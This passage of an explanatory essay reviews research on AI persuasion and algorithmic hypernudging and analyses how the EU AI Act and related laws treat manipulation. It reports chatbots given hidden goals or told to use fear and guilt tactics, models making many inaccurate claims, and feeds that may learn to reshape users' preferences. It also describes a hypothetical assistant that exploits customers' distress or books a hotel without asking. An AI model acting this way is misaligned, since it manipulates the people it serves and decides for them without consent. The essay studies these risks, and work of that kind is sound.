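In a more direct test of adaptation, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would do most to change the person's mind, given the conversation so far. This added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point effect of open-source models, but only 0.63 points to the effect of commercial models, which were already more persuasive.

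In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) looked at behaviour as well as belief. They ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and food supplements. One group read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side and had a hidden goal. Participants could then act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or staking a bonus payment on their investment strategy. They learned only afterwards that the petitions and investments were fictitious.

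The results depended heavily on the subject:

- **Finance:** The chatbot changed more beliefs than the cards did, and made people more willing to stake their bonus.
- **Public policy:** It changed more beliefs and made people readier to sign a petition, but did not reliably increase donations.
- **Health:** It reversed more people's preferences only when its instructions told it to use manipulative tactics, and it had no reliable effect on behaviour.

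Because the cards were also one-sided, these comparisons show roughly what a responsive system adds to a slanted selection of information. The finance result may have a harmless explanation, since Akbulut and colleagues suggest that chatting may have helped people engage with the technical details. In the public policy experiments, manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the chatbot was instructed to use them and 8.8 percent when it was not, but the two versions were about equally effective.

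The evidence that personalisation helps AI systems steer people is better for systems that respond to what someone does or writes than for those that use a personal profile. Responding in this way seems to make the steering moderately stronger, though none of these experiments isolates its effect in a commercial feed.

### What scale adds

Yeung argues that Facebook's reach makes its power "many orders of magnitude greater" than that of people who install speed humps. This is true of the total effect. If a nudge changes the decisions of 1.4 percent of people, it changes 14,000 decisions in a population of a million, but each person feels no more pressure than in a small trial. Facebook used the same reasoning to defend its tiny emotional contagion effects. Scale is therefore a reason to take weak influence seriously, but it does not show that the influence on each person is strong.

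A system with more users can steer each one more strongly because it has more data to learn from. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to pick the most persuasive replies. A platform with a billion users can run far more trials than that, including on the behaviour it wants to change.

Multiplying an experimental result by the number of users is still risky, because an effect measured in one country may be much larger or smaller in another. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

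### Months instead of minutes

Most of these studies measure what people believe after one short conversation. Yeung's claim is about systems that rearrange people's options every day for months or years, and the effects of a short conversation could build up or fade over that time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. That is a lot for a nine-minute conversation, but it doesn't show what effect a hundred conversations would have.

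A nudge can also weaken with repetition. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues showed people videos of an ideal version of themselves exercising, made by putting their faces on fitter people's bodies. In a one-week trial with 28 people, the videos improved performance, while motivational messages in a clone of the participant's voice did not. In a four-week trial with 31 people, those who watched the videos kept performing better than the control group, but they improved more slowly after two weeks. In interviews, participants described getting used to the videos, but also adopting the ideal self as a goal.

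The trials were small, and the participants knew what the videos were for. The videos also did not adapt to people's reactions. A hypernudge could change when someone starts to lose interest, so its effect might fade more slowly than that of the videos.

Guess and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of Yeung's claim in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They removed a hypernudge by switching consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly.

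A shorter experiment did find an effect on attitudes. In 2025 Piccardi and colleagues reported that moving hostile political posts up or down people's feeds on X for ten days changed their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

On this evidence, ranking substantially affects what people look at and for how long, but has little or no detectable effect on their political views. The effect on attention fits Yeung's account, which is mainly concerned with how companies channel attention and decisions. The evidence gives less support to her worry about what people come to want, though three months may be too short to test that, especially for users who had already spent years with a ranked feed.

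### From feeds to AI choice architects

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that software designed to maximise clicks on a feed can either find posts that suit the user or gradually change what the user wants, so that their clicks become easier to predict. He suggests that people with more extreme political views may be more predictable.

Suppose a user normally clicks on half the posts they see, or 50 in every 100. If the software starts with 20 posts about a political grievance, the user might click on only 6 of them but become so interested in the subject that they click on 64 of the next 80, for a total of 70. Software that chooses each post for its chance of an immediate click would not show those first 20. Software that maximises clicks over the whole period could learn to show them, even if nobody at the company intended it or knew about it.

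Russell identifies an incentive but does not measure an effect. His argument depends on the software optimising over a long enough period and on people's interests being this easy to change. The chronological feed experiment gives reason for caution about the second condition, at least for political attitudes.

Mills and Sætra extend the concern from feeds to AI in general. They describe a choice architect as a selector who picks, according to some objective, which option to promote and which nudge to promote it with. When software both makes this selection and puts it into effect, they call it an autonomous choice architect. A program that tells a health official which intervention is likely to help people stop smoking does not qualify, because the official still has to act on the advice.

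Mills and Sætra illustrate the idea with a restaurant app. At first the manager sets one menu for the daytime and another for the evening. Later the company has a machine-learning system build a menu for each customer from a large store of personal data, to maximise long-term profit. Nobody at the company can explain why a particular customer sees a particular menu. They argue that people are still responsible, because people chose the objective and deployed the system. The example also shows that the system needs little understanding of persuasion, as long as it can try different menus and measure what they earn.

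### When a chatbot is a hypernudge

A chatbot that openly argues for a position is probably not a hypernudge. Yeung's examples work by making some options more prominent than others, whereas a chatbot that argues gives people reasons they can examine and reject. Akbulut and colleagues likewise distinguish nudging, which changes the choice architecture, from manipulation. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, which suggests that the models persuaded people largely through their reasoning.

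The influence can still be harmful. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most effective techniques, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of the models' claims were inaccurate. But this is a problem of misinformation, which can occur without any choice architecture.

A chatbot that selects and orders options is a different case. Someone who asks for a hotel might get three suggestions, with one described first and most warmly. If they hesitate over the price, the chatbot can offer three others, then raise the subject again next week, when it predicts from its records that they are more likely to book. This is a system of nudges that responds to feedback, as Mills requires of a hypernudge, and it changes within seconds. If the operator also stores the conversation for other uses and adjusts the suggestions to trends among all its users, the system has every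 part of Yeung's feedback loop. The sponsored-product condition in the study by Shen and colleagues comes close to this, although the study lasted one session and measured beliefs instead of purchases.

Software of this kind exists, but there is little evidence of how well it works. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* describes a system designed to track users' clicks, hesitation times and facial expressions. The trial of its energy-saving version asked 15 users what they thought of the nudges, so it doesn't show whether anyone used less energy.

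A chatbot also goes beyond hypernudging if it books the hotel without asking, because it then makes the decision instead of guiding it. That puts it with the ticket machine and the automated lender in Yeung's scheme. Many assistants could argue for a hotel, put it at the top of the list and then book it, all in one conversation. If an experiment recorded only whether the person ended up in that hotel, researchers could not tell how much of the effect came from the hypernudge.

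## What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, but only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Many hypernudges fall outside the ban for that reason. The ban is in Article 5, which lists the Act's prohibited practices and has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

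### From academic concern to law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, addressed algorithmic steering in its February 2019 *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes*. In it, ministers warned that "sub-conscious and personalised levels of algorithmic persuasion" may affect people's ability to form opinions and decide independently. They encouraged governments to consider safeguards beyond data protection law and to hold public debates on where acceptable persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

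Much of this resembles Yeung's argument. Yeung also held that control over personal data does not protect people from being steered, and the ministers' concern about tools that "reconfigure social environments" is close to Yeung's account of choice architecture. But the declaration does not name any scholar or mention nudging, so the resemblance alone is not evidence that the ministers drew on the 2017 paper.

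*The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter by Smuha and Yeung (2025), traces how the EU came to propose banning some AI practices. In 2018 the European Commission resisted calls for new laws and instead convened a 52-member expert group to write voluntary ethics guidelines. The group published them in April 2019, with human agency and oversight first among seven requirements. In June it recommended new legal safeguards, including a precautionary approach to AI that poses unacceptable risks. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised legislation. Smuha and Yeung write that nobody will ever know whether the recommendations prompted that promise. The Commission's 2020 white paper ignored the precautionary idea, but its proposal for the Act, in April 2021, included a list of banned practices.

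Yeung was one of seven authors of a response that the University of Birmingham's LEADS Lab, which she headed, sent the Commission in August 2021. *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021) welcomed the list of proposed bans but criticised the ban on manipulation as too weak because it covered only "subliminal" techniques, a word that usually refers to stimuli too faint or brief to notice. But a chatbot that learns to trick people into revealing their passwords does so in sentences that anyone can read, and users of a feed can see every post it shows them.

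Smuha and colleagues also objected that the proposal counted only physical and psychological harm, leaving out financial loss and harm to autonomy. They pointed out that some damage, such as the possible effect of social media algorithms on democratic engagement, is hard to detect in any one person but serious for society. They would have allowed harmless subliminal techniques with free and informed consent, but only where the two sides had nearly equal power and the technique was plainly transparent. Few platforms could meet those conditions, so their position is consistent with Yeung's doubts about notice and consent.

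The final text differs from the proposal in several ways:

| | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Distorted behaviour | Must be the aim | Can be the aim or just the effect |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, including financial harm |
| Who suffers it | The person or another person | The person, another person or a group |
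| Protected vulnerabilities | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* attributes most of these changes to amendments from the European Parliament. Several match what the LEADS Lab had asked for, though this does not show that the Parliament was following its advice. Legislators did not adopt the lab's suggestion that interference with fundamental rights should be enough for a prohibition, even without harm. They also made the harm condition stricter by adding the word "significant", although the lab had already called the draft under-protective.

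### What the manipulation ban requires

Article 5(1)(a) applies to companies that supply AI systems and to those that use them. An authority has to establish all of the following:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
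4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

In February 2025, the European Commission explained how it interprets these conditions in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The guidelines are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*).

The Commission reads the first condition broadly. It counts a technique as subliminal if people are unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effect on their decisions. One example is "misdirection", drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. A ranked feed does something similar. A manipulative technique typically exploits a bias, a psychological vulnerability or someone's situation. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation, because the ban also covers a system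 that learned to manipulate people during training. This matters for feeds of the kind Stuart Russell describes, where software might learn to change users' interests without anyone at the company planning it.

The Act mentions nudging in one of its introductory paragraphs, which is on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page. The paragraph concerns AI that deceives people by "nudging them into decisions" in a way that impairs their autonomy. It also covers techniques that people know about but cannot control or resist, which puts the Act closer to Yeung than to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A company cannot escape the ban simply by putting up a notice, although the European Commission counts disclosure as one way to reduce the risk of deception.

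The Commission borrows from consumer law for the second condition. An authority has to show only that the technique is likely to change the behaviour of an average member of the targeted group, not that it has changed anyone's behaviour. Where the manipulation is highly personalised, the authority can look at its effect on a specific individual instead. Otherwise, a company could defend a message tailored to one anxious customer by pointing out that most people would have ignored it.

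For the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting one's behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) had proposed a similar definition with four parts: comprehension, accurate information, no manipulation and an understanding of the AI's influence. Including "no manipulation" makes the test somewhat circular, since it is meant to establish whether a manipulative technique has impaired the decision. Few people could explain how a ranked feed affects them, so the standard is demanding. But an authority would still have to show that the technique impaired their decision, not just that they knew little about rankings.

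### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires materially distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission's examples, as reported by the Future of Privacy Forum, include a toy that keeps children playing by encouraging increasingly risky challenges, and software that targets people in low-income postcodes with adverts for predatory loans.

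The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only a closed list of them. Someone who is grieving or has just lost a bet is not covered on that ground alone, even though a system that tracks behaviour might easily detect their state. The manipulation ban can still protect them if its own conditions are met. The vulnerability ban is less suited to hypernudging because it protects people in fairly stable categories, but hypernudges can also target weaknesses that last only an hour.

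### Three cases

A navigation app that recommends the quickest route is almost certainly legal, since it gives drivers what they asked for. If the app sends a driver down a slower road to collect mapping data and presents it as the best route, it arguably deceives the driver into taking a turn they would not otherwise have taken. But the driver loses only a few minutes, which is not significant harm. The practice might be prohibited if the company knowingly sent drivers down a dangerous road.

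A feed that maximises engagement is more likely to meet the harm condition. The European Commission accepts that addictive design can lead to anxiety, depression and insomnia, and that psychological harm may accumulate over time. The harm need not have occurred yet, so an authority could act against a feed if it had good grounds to expect that users would become ill.

Causation would be the main difficulty. The authority would need a plausible link from the ranking technique to the user's behaviour, and another from that behaviour to the harm. The chronological feed experiment around the 2020 US election supports the first link, because users spent much less time on the platforms without the algorithm. It provides little evidence for the second link, and people lose sleep for many reasons. The company could also argue that any manipulation was incidental and that it had taken suitable precautions,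 a defence that the Commission allows.

A shopping assistant that detects distress and times its offers accordingly comes closest to a banned practice. EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that chatbots can draw on earlier conversations with users who tend to trust them, which leaves those users open to lasting manipulation. Waiting until a customer is upset deliberately exploits their situation, and the customer probably does not know why the offer came then. The harm from buying a €40 jumper is too small for the ban to apply, but it could well apply if the assistant sells the customer a high-interest loan or encourages them to spend night after night until they are in debt.

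Detecting the distress is not in itself illegal. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education but, as Smuha and Yeung point out, permits it elsewhere. A shop whose software detected distress in a customer's voice would have to tell the customer it was doing so. In its guidelines, the Commission approves of a music service that detects listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, provided it doesn't give them too much depressing music.

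### Small harms to many people

The harm condition deals better with damage that builds up in one person than with damage spread across many. Suppose a shopping app steers 10 million people into each spending €2 a month on things they would not otherwise have bought. They lose €240 million a year in total, but only €24 each.

The Commission's position on such a case is not entirely clear. It treats the number of people affected as relevant to whether harm is significant, and it wants authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects. But it also insists that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". On that reading, the ban would not cover the app. This gap is especially serious for hypernudges, because Yeung's argument about their power depends heavily on scale, and the average effects of nudges are often small. The LEADS Lab had identified the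 problem in 2021, when it recommended that the ban cover harm to "collective interests and values". The final Act protects groups of people, which is not quite the same as protecting collective interests and values.

Smuha and Yeung remained sceptical of the finished Act, which they warned "may deliver far less than it promises". They argue that it leaves the meaning of key terms open and gives industry too much room to interpret its own duties. Most of their examples concern high-risk systems, which providers largely assess for themselves. By contrast, national authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. Still, the company that runs a feed is the first to decide whether the feed's effects are "significant", and it holds most of the data needed to check that decision.

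### Why the ban might be narrow

The European Commission says that authorities should interpret Article 5 narrowly because violations of it interfere the most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. A narrow reading is reasonable because an app that reminds people to take their medicine may rely on the same mental shortcuts as one that sells them shoes. Without a harm condition, a company could risk a fine of 7 percent of its turnover for where it places a button. The introductory paragraph that mentions nudging also protects "common and legitimate commercial practices", such as lawful advertising. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission does not regard adverts personalised by AI as inherently manipulative, provided they avoid the banned techniques.

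A recent addition to Article 5 bans AI that produces non-consensual intimate images. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The wording that Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* requires explicit consent from the person shown, but no proof of significant harm. Legislators could leave out a harm condition because the image itself is the wrong. A manipulative ranking may look just like a helpful one, so a ban on manipulation needs a test to tell them apart. Harm is a workable test, but using it means that the Act does not treat the loss of autonomy, where Yeung's objection begins, as enough on its own.

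### Other EU rules

A hypernudge that Article 5 does not prohibit may still break another law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on unfair selling, bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make consumers make a purchase decision they would not otherwise have made. It does not require significant harm, so it fits the shopping assistant and the €2 purchases better than the AI Act does. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to process personal data fairly, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that European data protection authorities treat some nudging as a breach of that duty.

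The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. The ban excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, and it does not apply to a shop selling through its own website.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would close part of this gap. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the consumer directive, ban all traders from using manipulative interfaces, and let the Commission fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. It would also extend the definition of vulnerability to any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. That could include distressed shoppers, whom Article 5(1)(b) does not cover. But the Commission dropped a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities,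 even though its own impact assessment had favoured it.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also expressly count continuing to use a service as a consumer decision, so an authority could challenge a feed design that keeps people scrolling even if they buy nothing (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). This proposal and a separate one on children's safety, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

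In *Digital Fairness Act*, Stanciuc (2026) describes one proposed remedy, an off switch for addictive features. It would make a feed easier to avoid, and so closer to an ordinary nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. But users would have to find the switch and choose to use it, and people tend to keep default settings. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises the proposal for leaving too much responsibility with users, much as Yeung criticised notice and consent. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.
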